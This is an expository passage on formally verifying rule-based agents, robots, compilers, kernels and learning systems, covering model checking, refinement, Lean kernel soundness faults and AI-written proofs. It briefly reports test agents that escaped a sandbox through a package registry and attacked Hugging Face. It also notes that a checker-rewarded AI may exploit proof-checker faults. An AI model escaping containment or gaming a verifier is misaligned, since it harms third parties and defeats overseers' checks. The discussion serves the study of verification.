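In the proofs above, a person had to find the key idea, such as replacing "never flat" by $b \geq d$. For a system with many rules, software can do some of this work. Waldinger and Stickel (1992), in *Proving Properties Of Rule-Based Systems*, encoded the rules as axioms, along with a description of how the rule language operates and facts about the subject. Questions about the system then become conjectures to prove from the axioms, for example that the system always stops, that it can never reach a certain state, or that its rules are consistent. For the corridor robot, the conjecture would be that no state with $b < d$ is reachable. They also used a series of attempted proofs to develop the specification gradually.

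Dyoub and Lisi (2025), in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, look for faults in the set of rules itself. Their rules for ethical decisions are "fuzzy", so a statement such as "the risk is high" can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. They translate the rules into a Petri net, a diagram in which markers pass from conditions to conclusions. They can then detect missing, contradictory, circular and redundant rules from the graph of every state the net can reach.

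Contradictions are easy to overlook when they involve more than two rules. Suppose a care robot has these three:

- If a confused patient refuses medicine, the risk is high.
- If the risk is high and a nurse is on duty, call the nurse.
- If a confused patient refuses medicine and a nurse is on duty, do not call the nurse.

Together, the rules tell the robot both to call the nurse and not to, even though no two of them contradict each other. A search of this kind can find the conflict, but people still have to decide which rule to remove.

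### Examining every state

Model checking does not require the engineer to find an invariant, but it does require a finite model. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, defines such a model as a set of states, a set of starting states, a list of possible transitions, and labels that record which basic facts are true in each state. For the robot with a capacity of 10, a state is a pair $(d, b)$ and the starting state is $(0, 10)$. The model checker applies all three requests to this state, records any new states, applies the requests to those, and continues until no new states appear. In a corridor with room for at least five cells, it finds 36 states, and $b \geq d$ in all of them.

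These 36 states cover all of the roughly 3.5 billion sequences of 20 requests, and longer ones too, because the robot's next action depends only on its current state and the current request. But the result holds only for a battery capacity of 10 units. A capacity of 11 requires a new check, whereas the proof by induction covers every capacity. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) describe the same trade-off in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*. Deductive proof can give stronger and more general results than model checking, but it usually takes a long time and needs highly skilled people.

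If the property fails, the model checker returns a sequence of steps that leads to the failure. When a step may use 2 units, one such sequence is to move outward, wait eight times, and slip on the way home.

Model checkers can also handle promises that no finite run can refute, such as "whenever the robot is away, it eventually gets back to the charger". In linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, this is

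$$\mathbf{G}\,(\text{away} \Rightarrow \mathbf{F}\ \text{at charger}),$$

where $\mathbf{G}$ means "always" and $\mathbf{F}$ means "eventually". The program builds a small automaton that accepts exactly the runs that break the promise, combines it with the model, and searches for a loop that the robot could repeat for ever without returning. For this robot there is no such loop, since every step away from the charger uses up a unit of charge.

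When slips happen at random, a designer may prefer to know how likely a failure is. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes probabilistic model checking, which computes the probability of reaching an unsafe state. Suppose each step has an independent 1 per cent chance of using 2 units of charge instead of 1. A robot five cells from home with 5 units of charge gets back only if it never slips, which has probability $0.99^5 \approx 0.951$, so it runs out of charge about 4.9 per cent of the time. Over fourteen such journeys, the probability of at least one failure is above one half.

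### Checking an agent's decisions

Much of the work on model checking AI systems concerns *BDI agents*, programs that keep explicit lists of beliefs, desires and intentions. Beliefs are what the program treats as true, desires are its long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. The programmer supplies plans, each with a triggering event, a condition on the beliefs, and a list of actions. A BDI agent is often the top layer of software in a robot or vehicle, above the control software that steers and brakes.

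The model checker needs a finite model, but the world around a robot is continuous and unpredictable. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues therefore change the property. Instead of $\Box\,\neg\text{bad}$, "nothing bad ever happens", they check

$$\Box\, \mathbf{B}\, \neg\text{bad},$$

where $\Box$ means "at all future moments" and $\mathbf{B}$ means "the agent believes". They first work out what information can reach the agent, and the model checker then tries every combination of it, including combinations that may never occur in reality. For a search-and-rescue robot, one can check that if the agent believes it has found a trapped human, then eventually it either believes the human is free or intends to free the human.

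A result like this covers the agent's decisions but not their effects. If the corridor robot's gauge reads 5 when the true charge is 3, the robot follows its rule and still runs out of charge. Dennis and colleagues accept this limit and rely on a separate analysis of the control system to determine the effects of the agent's actions. They argue that a model that also included the real world would contain many hidden assumptions that its users might never notice.

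The model checker in this work is Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF). According to *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026), AJPF checks the code that the agent will run in operation, not a separate description of it, and does so beforehand, so it does not slow the agent.

In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) used AJPF on a four-wheeled robot for inspecting nuclear sites. Ordinary navigation software drives the robot, and a small BDI agent supervises it. The agent has a single plan. If it believes an obstacle is too close, it sends a stop command and adds the belief that the robot has stopped. The requirement was for the robot to stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres.

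The property they proved is considerably weaker. AJPF cannot express exact times, so "immediately" became "eventually", which a robot could satisfy by stopping only after it hits the wall. The plan itself adds the belief "stopped", so the proof does not establish that the wheels have stopped turning. The published listing of the test environment supplies the belief "stopped" at random but includes no source for the belief "too close". If nothing supplied it, the property would be vacuous, like the backup rule for a silent smoke detector.

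Benjumea and colleagues also gave a deductive proof about the component that passes driving commands to the wheels. After a stop request, this component replaces every command with zero speed. In laboratory tests, they moved obstacles into the robot's way, and it stopped every time. They do not claim to have verified the sensor processing or the operating system, and they point out that stopping may not be safe if the robot is near a hazard.

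### ETHAN and the erratic aircraft

In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues applied model checking to an agent that weighs ethical concerns. Their prototype, ETHAN, is a belief-desire-intention (BDI) language for agents that control uncrewed aircraft. In normal flight, the agent uses plans that comply with the Rules of the Air, the traffic rules for pilots. In *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, Dennis and Fisher (2018) state the underlying assumption that the system counts as ethical by default in normal circumstances, because other tests or proofs are supposed to have established this.

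Ethical reasoning begins only when the agent has no plan left or has tried one without success. An external planner then proposes new plans and labels each with the ethical concerns it might violate. The agent's *ethical policy* ranks each concern for the current phase of flight, with higher numbers for graver violations. The agent prefers the plan whose gravest violation ranks lowest. If two plans tie, it prefers the one with fewer violations.

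In the scenario that the researchers model checked, another aircraft approaches head-on. The agent turns right, as the Rules of the Air require, but the other aircraft keeps coming. The planner now offers three plans:

| Plan | Concerns at risk, with rank |
|---|---|
| Turn left | breaking the turn-right rule (2) |
| Emergency landing | flying below 500 feet (2), hitting objects on the ground (3), hitting an aircraft (4) |
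| Return to base | hitting an aircraft (4) |

The agent turns left. When the intruder matches this change of course too, it returns to base.

In the model check, the intruder could appear or disappear at any point, so each plan could succeed or fail, and the checker covered every order in which the agent might try the plans. Dennis and colleagues verified, for each of the four concerns, that if the chosen plan violates that concern, every plan the agent has not yet tried violates it or one at least as grave. Each check explored 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds.

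The four properties do not establish that the agent will always make the most ethical choice, although the paper concludes that it is certain to. Suppose turning left has failed, and a faulty agent chooses the emergency landing before the return to base. Both plans risk hitting an aircraft, and the landing adds two further risks, so it is the wrong choice under the policy. All four properties still hold, because the return to base also violates a concern of the highest rank. Dennis and colleagues mention that further properties of the same kind could establish that the agent always picks the best option.

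They also left out much of the system. The planner was a stand-in with fixed answers for each scenario, so the check did not show that a real planner would label its plans correctly. If a planner failed to label a field as having people in it, the agent would choose the field and still comply with its policy. Every phase of flight had to be known in advance, and only one could apply at a time. If two overlap, the agent may be unable to compare concerns from one with concerns from the other. The researchers also had to add beliefs to the agent just for the check, which they call undesirable because such additions can affect how the program runs.

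They described two more scenarios but did not report model checking them. In one, the brakes fail as the aircraft lines up for take-off. It can turn left into the runway lights, turn right towards a member of staff, or carry straight on towards an aircraft with people on board. According to the text, hitting that aircraft has the most serious rank, 4, and damage to the agent's own aircraft has rank 1. The printed code swaps these ranks. This may just be a slip in the listing, but an agent that ran the code would carry straight on. A check would reveal the mistake only if it used the ranks from the text rather than the code.

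Sometimes researchers have to change a design before they can prove anything about it. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield verified a "consequence engine" in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015). The engine predicts the outcomes of a robot's possible actions and selects the most ethical one. The original engine gave each action several scores, such as one for how close people would come to danger, and calculated their weighted sum. Dennis and Fisher later described the verified version as using logical rules to compare how severe each outcome is and whether it affects a human or the robot. This version is better suited to model checking, but the proof does not apply to the weighted sum.

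### State explosion

A model of 54 states is tiny. A model with $n$ yes-or-no variables can have up to $2^n$ states, so each additional variable can double the work. This growth is known as *state explosion*. The maximum is 1,024 states for ten variables, 1,048,576 for 20, and more than a billion for 30. The ETHAN checks covered between two and three states per second. If the time grew in proportion to the number of states, 20 variables would take about five days and 30 about 14 years. Part of those 21 to 25 seconds may be fixed startup time, and other model checkers are far faster, but even at a million states per second, 60 variables would take more than 36,000 years.

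Combining simple systems also multiplies the number of states. One corridor robot with a capacity of 10 has 36 states, two have $36^2 = 1{,}296$, and ten have $36^{10}$, or about 3.7 million billion. If each robot has its own corridor, an engineer can check one robot and apply the result to all ten without examining the combinations. When the parts affect each other, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues recommend *assume-guarantee* reasoning, in which the engineer checks each agent separately under stated assumptions about the others, then proves deductively that the results fit together.

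Other remedies reduce the work within a single check. *Symbolic* model checking represents a whole set of states with one formula, so a condition like $b \geq d$ can stand for billions of states. *Partial-order reduction* avoids trying the same independent actions in different orders. If two robots move in separate corridors, for example, it makes no difference which moves first. *Bounded* model checking examines only runs up to a chosen length, so it is good at finding faults but does not by itself prove anything about longer runs.

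*Abstraction* replaces detailed states with coarser ones. For the corridor robot, let $m = b - d$ be its spare charge. The design allows an outward move only if $m \geq 2$, and the move lowers $m$ by 2. It allows waiting only if $m \geq 1$, and waiting lowers $m$ by 1. A move towards the charger leaves $m$ unchanged. The model checker therefore only has to track whether $m$ is 0, 1, or at least 2, and whether the robot is at the charger. Checking the resulting six states proves that $m$ never becomes negative for any capacity and any corridor.

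The coarser model can also cause false alarms. Suppose the engineer asks whether a robot with 10 units can always carry out two outward requests in a row after recharging. It can, because $m$ falls from 10 to 8 and then to 6. In the six-state model, however, "2 and more" might mean exactly 2, which would leave nothing to spare after one move, so the model checker reports a failure that cannot happen. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues accept this risk and use a coarse model that allows more behaviour than the real world does. A more detailed model would give fewer false alarms but bring back many of the states the abstraction removed.

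## Carrying the proof from the design to the running program

Abstraction makes a proof easier by removing detail from a model, but an engineer who turns a proven design into code adds detail, such as variables, delays and number formats that weren't in the design. The design's proof covers the program only if none of these additions produces behaviour that the design rules out. Showing this is called proving *refinement*.

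### Matching each step of the program to the design

Suppose somebody codes the corridor robot, which moves outward only if $b \geq d+2$ and so always keeps enough charge $b$ to cover its distance $d$ from the charger. The program stores $d$ and $b$ in two variables, but its memory also holds things the design has no terms for, such as the motor speed. The engineer therefore writes down a relation $R(c, a)$, which means that the program state $c$ represents the design state $a$, and proves two conditions:

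1. Every state in which the program can start represents a starting state of the design.
2. If $c$ represents $a$ and the program can step from $c$ to $c'$, then either $c'$ still represents $a$, or the design allows a step from $a$ to some $a'$ that $c'$ represents.

In symbols, with an arrow for a possible step, the second condition is

$$R(c,a) \wedge c \to c' \ \Rightarrow\ R(c',a)\ \lor\ \exists a'\,\big(a \to a' \wedge R(c',a')\big).$$

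The first alternative allows for internal work, such as refreshing a display. By induction on the number of steps, every state the program reaches represents a state the design can reach. Since $b \geq d$ holds in all of those design states, it also holds for the program's two variables.

The second condition catches mistakes that are easy to miss on paper. A programmer might write the test for moving outward as $b - 2 \geq d$, which is the same inequality, but many languages have a whole-number type with no negative values, and in its 32-bit version $1 - 2$ gives 4,294,967,295. Suppose a robot with a capacity of 10 has moved out one cell and waited eight times, so that $d = 1$ and $b = 1$. If it is asked to move outward, the test succeeds and the robot drives to $d = 2$ with an empty battery. From $d = 1$, $b = 1$ the design allows only the step home, so the refinement proof fails. The version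 $b - d \geq 2$ is safe because $b$ is never smaller than $d$, so the subtraction never drops below zero. The engineer needs the design's invariant to prove this about the code.

The lift that updates its floor display between reading the door sensor and starting the motor fails in the same way, because it can start the motor with the doors open, and the design has no step that does this.

Refinement carries over properties of the form "this never happens", but not promises that something will eventually happen. A program that freezes at the start takes no steps, so it meets both conditions, but its robot never gets back to the charger. To carry over a promise, the engineer must also prove that the program cannot go on doing internal work for ever. Refinement can also fail to preserve secrecy. If a design lets either of two lifts answer a call, a program may choose between them according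 to whether the top-floor flat is empty. The design allows both choices, but a burglar watching the lifts could learn whether the flat is empty.

### An operating system kernel and a compiler

Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved refinement for a real operating system kernel, seL4, in 2009. A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls memory and decides which programs may communicate. They used Isabelle, a *proof assistant*, which is a program that helps people write formal proofs and checks every step. They proved that the kernel's C code does only what an abstract specification of its functions allows. The code had about 8,700 lines and the proof about 200,000, or about 23 lines of proof for each line of C. The work took roughly 20 person-years, about 11 of them on the proof of seL4 itself and the rest on reusable tools and libraries. They assumed that the compiler, the hardware,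 the start-up code and some 600 lines of assembly code were correct.

A compiler translates source code into machine instructions, and a mistake in the compiler can make a correct program behave incorrectly. Xavier Leroy's CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that, if it produces machine code from a source program that has no undefined operations, the machine code behaves only in ways the source program allows. This is refinement again, with the source program as the design, and one proof covers every such program. The theorem allows CompCert to reject programs, so a compiler that rejected every program would also satisfy it. In 2009 Leroy put the development at about three person-years and 42,000 lines for the proof assistant Coq (now called Rocq), with 14 per cent of the lines for the compiler itself and 76 per cent for its proof.

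Later attempts to find faults in these systems are a fair test of the proofs' value. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues generated random C programs and compared the results from different compilers. Every compiler they tested translated some programs wrongly. CompCert's wrong translations came from parts that had no proof, and after Leroy fixed these errors, testing found no more in about six years of processor time.

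The computer scientist Lawrence Paulson, one of the creators of Isabelle, cites this kind of result in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (2025). He thinks the evidence suggests that bugs do not turn up in verified code. Klein told him that the seL4 team still tests code that the proof assumes is correct and configurations it doesn't cover. The team also tests verified code to see how fast it runs, whether it works with various libraries and whether its functions do what people intended. Two systems are a small sample, and both came from expert teams who wrote the code with a proof in mind. But random testing found faults in the unproved parts of CompCert, so its failure to find any in the proved parts is informative.

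### A learning system with proved gradients

In *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics* (2017), Selsam, Liang and Dill applied the same approach to the code that trains a neural network. Bugs in such code are hard to notice because noisy data, a poor choice of model or an unlucky setting can also make a network learn badly, and developers tend to suspect these before they suspect a programming error.

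Training adjusts each weight according to the *gradient*, which measures how the network's error (its "loss") changes when that weight changes slightly. Selsam and colleagues explain their method with the function $\log(1 + e^x)$, whose gradient is $e^x/(1+e^x)$. Suppose a programmer codes $1/(1+e^x)$ instead and tries to prove it correct in the proof assistant Lean. After the standard simplifications, Lean displays what remains to be proved:

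$$\frac{1}{1+e^x} = \frac{e^x}{1+e^x}.$$

Nobody can prove this equation for every $x$, so the program is wrong, and the right-hand side shows what it should compute. A test at $x = 0$ would have missed the mistake because both sides equal one half there.

Their full system, Certigrad, handles networks that make random choices during the computation, so it can only estimate the gradient from samples. Let $\theta$ be a weight, $g$ the network's graph of operations, and $X$ the random values that arise when it runs. The main theorem is

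$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{bprop}(g, \theta, X)\big] = \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{cost}(g, X)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the random choices, $\nabla_\theta$ for the gradient, and bprop for the procedure that computes the estimate. The estimates are therefore right on average. Selsam and colleagues trained a network on images of handwritten digits with Certigrad, and it performed about as well as the same network trained in TensorFlow, a widely used library without such a proof.

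The theorem has limits even as a statement about the code. The proof takes standard facts about real numbers, gradients and integrals as axioms, and a single false axiom, perhaps one missing a precondition, could make any false theorem provable. For speed, the system uses an ordinary library, Eigen, for matrix operations, so the theorem applies only if Eigen computes the same functions as the versions in the proof. The proof also assumes exact real numbers, but the machine rounds them.

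The proof covers even less of what a user wants from the trained model. If the true gradient is 3, an estimator that returns 1003 half the time and −997 the other half is right on average but far too noisy to train with. Even with good estimates, training can still produce a model that performs badly on new pictures. And if half-open lift doors are labelled closed in the training data, a program with perfect gradients will learn to call them closed.

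### The dispute over proofs about real machines

Long before seL4, two papers argued that projects of this kind were bound to fail. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) pointed out that a published proof settles little by itself. Alfred Kempe's proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before somebody found the flaw. In another case, American and Japanese topologists announced contradictory results and exchanged proofs, but neither group could find a mistake in the other's. Mathematicians gain confidence in a proof later, as colleagues read it, restate it in their own terms, generalise it and use it. De Millo and colleagues argued that nobody would do this for the proof of a program because it is too long and dull to read, so one could only believe it blindly or not at all. They added that real programs keep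 changing, that their specifications are themselves complicated, and that success with small programs might not extend to large ones.

The paper pleased some practitioners. Allan Pomerantz, who managed business computing at a services company, wrote in a *Letter to the Editor* (1979) that it had explained to him why he should not look for formal correctness proofs. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport wrote his own *Letter to the Editor* (1979) about the journal's rules for publishing algorithms, which had appeared in the same issue as the paper. The rules covered the form of the code and even the comments but did not require any argument that the algorithm worked. Lamport wanted the journal to change this, though readers took his letter as a rebuttal of De Millo and colleagues. In a later note, he credits their paper with excellent observations but objects that it offered a choice between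 sensible engineers who ignore verification and naive enthusiasts who expect everything from it. His request fell between these positions, because an argument for correctness need not be a formal proof.

The claim that an unread proof cannot give confidence has not held up well. Hardly anyone has read the 200,000 lines of proof about seL4, but a program has checked every line, which is not true of most mathematical proofs. Recto's *On Proofs, Programs, and Houses* (2020) likewise finds that seL4 and CompCert show De Millo, Lipton and Perlis's paper to have been too pessimistic, but shares its doubts about moving from toy programs to real systems. De Millo and Lipton still defended the paper at an online event where the moderator also agreed with them, according to Computational Complexity's *I went to the “debate” about Program Verif and the Lipton-Demillo-Perlis paper* (2021). They still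 have a point about change, because anyone who edits verified code must also repair the proof. The social process they described also remains, since people still have to read and argue over the specification and the program that checks the proof, though these are much shorter than the proof.

The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in *Program verification* (1988). He argued that we can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a running program is part of a physical process, and our knowledge of physical processes is never certain. He concluded that verification could not, even in theory, be a completely reliable guarantee of what a program does. He was disputing the computer scientist Tony Hoare's 1969 claim that one can in principle deduce every consequence of running a program from its text alone.

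The logician Jon Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, thought that both sides had blurred the difference between a thing and a mathematical model of it, a mistake he called the Fallacy of Identification. A correctness proof is about a model of the computer, and it applies to the computer itself to the extent that the model fits. The same is true whenever mathematics is applied to the physical world, and computers are an easy case because people built them and know fairly well how they work. A reader, Richard Dudley, then complained that Barwise had quoted Hoare without the words "in any given environment". Barwise replied that this phrase was just as ambiguous, since it could mean the machine's actual surroundings or a mathematical description of them.

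Barwise worried more about a system's surroundings than about the machine itself. Many so-called bugs arise because the designers did not foresee a situation or a way of using the system. To prove that a whole system does its job, one would need a model of its users, including what they believe about it and whether they can use a mouse. He wrote that modelling the computer or the solar system is easy by comparison.

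Paulson answers Fetzer similarly, pointing out that Newton's laws are strictly speaking false but were accurate enough to land people on the moon. He thinks Fetzer's argument works only against someone who wants to give up testing altogether. He also says testing alone is not enough. An experienced driver can predict from a drive round the block how a car will cope with a steep hill, but a computer can be like a car that drives beautifully and explodes if exactly 26 leaves blow underneath it.

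Fetzer was right that no proof guarantees the behaviour of a physical machine, but it does not follow that there is little to gain from verification, as he also held. Test results are uncertain for the same reason, since they too are knowledge about physical things, yet nobody concludes that engineers should stop testing. A proof can remove one source of failure, which is faulty reasoning from the model to the property.

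### What remains to be trusted

The *trusted base* of a proof is everything the proof relies on but does not establish. Kang and Kim, who treat an exploit as a witness that a system is unsafe, divide it into four parts: the verifier, the logical theory, the definitions, and the match between the model and the deployed system.

The verifier must be sound, which means that it accepts only real proofs. It is a program and can have bugs like any other.

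The theory is the set of axioms and rules in which the proof is written. For a claim of the form "this bad thing never happens", the theory only has to be consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its opposite, and its theorems need not all be true. Suppose a consistent theory proved a program safe, but some run led to a violation. Anyone could work through that run step by step, and the record would amount to a proof in the theory that a violation occurs. The theory would then prove the program both safe and unsafe, so it would not be consistent. Kang and Kim regard this as a good exchange. The engineer relies on a single assumption, which all proofs in the theory share and logicians have studied for about a century, instead of taking the safety of each new program on trust.

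The definitions must mean what people think they mean. In *A better Lean checker* (2025), Jason Rute shows how to make Lean accept the theorem $1 + 0 = 0$ by first telling it that "+" on whole numbers stands for multiplication. Since one times zero is zero, the proof is correct, but the printed theorem still reads $1 + 0 = 0$. A mistaken specification can mislead readers in the same way, even when the proof about the program is correct.

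Hardware faults can make the deployed system behave differently from the model. Paulson recalls in *50 years of proof assistants* that Intel's Pentium processor was found in 1994 to divide some numbers slightly wrongly. Even with a valid proof that it computed averages correctly, a program would have gotten some of them wrong on that chip.

Kang and Kim's example is from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing AI agents on hacking tasks in an isolated environment whose only link to the internet was a registry for downloading software packages. The agents found that they could also make the registry send requests to other servers. They escaped, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had tested the environment but had no proof that it was secure. Kang and Kim point out that a proof would not have helped if it had relied on a model of the environment in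 which the registry could only fetch packages. Attackers look for differences between the model and the real system, so a model that is good enough for ordinary use may not be good enough against them.

### Faults in a proof checker

Lean is a useful case for judging the first part of the trusted base, because people and AI systems searched it hard for faults in 2026. Most of Lean helps people find proofs, and errors there should do no harm, since a small component called the *kernel* checks every finished proof. But a fault in the kernel is serious. If the kernel accepts a proof of "False", a statement that can never be true, it will accept a proof of anything, because every statement follows from a contradiction.

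The Lean (2026) release notes for 22 July report such a fault, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. Exploiting it required running malicious code in the same process as the kernel, and anyone who could do that already had simpler ways to cheat. The fault did not affect Comparator, the tool Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from untrusted sources.

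The next fault was worse. According to a post-mortem that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture on 25 July, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Mathematicians have tried to settle it for nearly a century. Lean accepted the disproof only because its kernel did not check some parts of a certain kind of definition. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of False, and the developers published a repair an hour later.

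This fault also worked against comparator, as Lean (2026) acknowledges in its notes for that day. The usual remedy is to run the proof through a second checker written by other people. One such checker, nanoda, lacked this fault but had another, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. Two independent checkers rarely have the same accidental fault, but they give less protection against somebody who can study both and build a proof to exploit their faults.

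On 21 August, Lean's developers removed three more ways to prove False. Daniel Selsam, the Certigrad paper's first author, who now works at OpenAI, had reported them after searching with the company's internal models.

- The kernel often has to decide whether two expressions are equal. Its test never answers yes wrongly, but it sometimes answers no to expressions that are equal. To save time, the kernel stored each yes and combined them, so that after "A equals B" and "B equals C" it would also answer yes for A and C, even where a direct test would have answered no. Its answer thus depended on the order of earlier questions. A specially built input used this to create a definition that contradicted itself.
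- Another test, for whether an expression is a proposition, answered no to certain malformed expressions that it should have rejected. The resulting false proof also got past nanoda.
- The third fault was in memory management. Lean counts how many parts of a computation are using an object and frees the memory when the count reaches zero. The counter had 32 bits, so on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory an attacker could push it past its maximum and back to zero while the object was still in use. The robot's faulty battery test goes wrong for a similar reason.

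That release did not fix everything. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed that it displayed a tiny, bogus proof of the theorem as checked. The next version fixed the problem.

None of this gives much reason to doubt seL4 or other proofs that people wrote in good faith. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* reports that people have found faults like Lean's in Isabelle and many other proof assistants. Lean's September notes explain that only input constructed for the purpose could trigger the three August faults. These faults do matter for proofs from an untrusted source. An AI system that its developers reward whenever the checker accepts its output is such a source, even if nobody intends to cheat, because exploiting a fault in the checker earns the same reward as a proof.

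Besides using several checkers, one can prove a checker correct. *Lean4Lean* (2024) does this for parts of a Lean kernel written in Lean, and uncovered a soundness fault in the process. Such a proof also depends on a checker and a theory, so it makes the trusted base smaller but cannot remove it.

### Proofs that AI systems write

Writing the proof used to take the most work, and for seL4 it took 20 person-years. By late 2026, AI systems were writing proofs on a scale no team of people could match. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines of Lean, according to Trail of Bits, about 65 times the length of the original seL4 proof. In October 2026, OpenAI published more than 700 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs. Kang and Kim explain that the model proposing the proofs doesn't have to be reliable as long as the verifier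 is sound.

Proofs about software have also become easier to write. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, describes in slides from 2026 how a general-purpose AI system converted zlib, a widely used compression library, from C into Lean. The Lean version passed the library's test suite. The system then proved that compressing any data of less than one gibibyte and decompressing the result gives back the original, at every compression level. The theorem is about the Lean version, so the C code people run could still contain errors. It also doesn't require the compressed file to be any smaller, so a pair of programs that just copied the data would satisfy it. This is one reason to run the tests too.

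Sadalski, Guo and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write Lean proofs for 89 published algorithms that make language models faster or smaller. Their paper, *AutoAssumption*, has the largest set of proofs about AI software in these sources. Of the 89 algorithms, 26 concern *speculative decoding*, in which a small model drafts the next words and the large model accepts or replaces them. This is meant to save time without changing the large model's output.

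A case with two words shows what there is to prove. Suppose the large model would choose "yes" with probability 0.7 and "no" with 0.3, while the small model drafts them with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. The rule always accepts "yes". It accepts "no" with probability $0.3/0.6 = 0.5$ and otherwise replaces it with "yes". The final probabilities are then

$$P(\text{no}) = 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3, \qquad P(\text{yes}) = 0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.7,$$

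exactly those of the large model. The agents proved this kind of exactness for eight published algorithms, five of which had claimed it without a proof.

These proofs don't show that an algorithm is fast or that a compressed model still answers well. Sadalski and colleagues measure that with benchmarks, much as the Certigrad team had to train a network to see whether it learned. There is also a gap between the proof and the program, because the algorithms are written in Python and Lean checks a proof about a translation of them. One agent describes the Python code in a mathematical document, a test checks that the document accounts for every line of logic, and a second agent translates the document into Lean. Accounting for every line is weaker than refinement, because an agent can account for a line and still misdescribe what it does.

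Human readers therefore have less to read, but they must read it carefully. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* reports that, for one release of ten AI-written mathematical results, someone who trusts Lean can read twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages of argument. The reader must still check whether each statement, with all the definitions it uses, matches the claim in the accompanying text. At the time of the report, only AI agents had reviewed the release, and peer review had not begun. For a program, the reader must also judge whether the specification expresses what people want and whether the proof applies to the code that will run.

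## What can be proved about a learning system before it is trained

A proof about a program starts from a rule or from code. Before a learning system is trained, the engineer can describe the network's layers and the training procedure, but the most important part, the decision rule, does not exist yet. It will be in the weights, which training sets from data that may not have been collected yet.

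Some proofs are still possible before training. An engineer can prove something about the training procedure, restrict the weights so that every allowed choice gives the network the desired property, or surround the network with a small fixed component that works the same way whatever the weights are.

### How many examples are enough

Suppose the lift manufacturer wants to train a component that tells open doors from closed ones. Each function that training could produce is a *hypothesis*, and $H$ is the set of all of them. The engineer assumes that $H$ is finite and fixed before training, that the training examples are independent draws from one source, and that the lift will later get its pictures from the same source. The *error* of a hypothesis is the probability that it gives the wrong answer on a new example. If the number of training examples $m$ satisfies

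$$m \geq \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon},$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$, every hypothesis in $H$ that fits all $m$ examples has an error of at most $\varepsilon$. Researchers call this kind of guarantee *probably approximately correct*, or PAC.

The proof starts with a single hypothesis whose error is above $\varepsilon$. It gets one random example right with probability below $1-\varepsilon$, and $m$ independent examples right with probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. There are at most $|H|$ such hypotheses, so the probability that at least one of them fits all the examples is below $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$. For the stated $m$, this is at most $\delta$.

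The engineer can therefore calculate $m$ before taking a single picture. If training only sets 20 switches, each on or off, then $|H| = 2^{20}$. For $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.01$ the formula gives

$$\frac{13.86 + 4.61}{0.01} \approx 1{,}850$$

examples. Greater confidence is cheap: reducing $\delta$ from one in a hundred to one in a million takes only about 920 more. A larger set of hypotheses is expensive. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has $2^{16{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings and needs about 1.1 trillion examples. At one per second, labelling them would take some 35,000 years.

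Even with enough examples, the guarantee only limits the average error. Suppose one picture in 200 shows a door behind a large suitcase. A component that gets all of these pictures wrong and all the others right has an error of 0.5 per cent, well within the limit of 1 per cent. In a lift that makes 2,000 trips a day, that is about ten mistakes a day, all involving passengers with large suitcases. The bound could exclude every mistake only if each possible input were more likely than $\varepsilon$, and any single camera picture is far less likely than that. The guarantee also stops applying when the source of the pictures changes, for example when the manufacturer installs the same lift at an airport, where suitcases are common.

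### Bounds for language models

Training often produces a model that gets some of its examples wrong. Delseny and colleagues give the usual form of the guarantee for this case: with high probability, the true error is at most the error on the training examples plus an extra term. For a finite $H$, one version of the extra term is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

With a billion 16-bit weights and a million examples, this comes to about 74, so the theorem guarantees an error rate of at most about 7,400 per cent. Researchers call such a bound *vacuous* because every model satisfies it.

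Counting the bits needed to describe the trained model, instead of all the bits its weights could hold, can give a tighter bound. If the engineer fixes a code in advance and the model's description in that code takes $C$ bits, then $C$ roughly replaces $\log_2|H|$. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that Dziugaite and Roy obtained a useful bound in 2017 for a three-layer network that recognized handwritten digits. Later work extended such bounds to the language model LLaMA2, but only with its weights rounded to 2 bits, so they may not hold for the original model.

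Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, obtained generalization bounds for language models with roughly a billion weights. The models learned from tasks whose answers a program can check, such as math problems and database queries. The researchers took the original model as given and described only the change that further training made to it. To keep this description short, they trained a "teacher" without restrictions, then trained a "student" to imitate it while adjusting very few numbers, in the extreme case one, and rounded those numbers.

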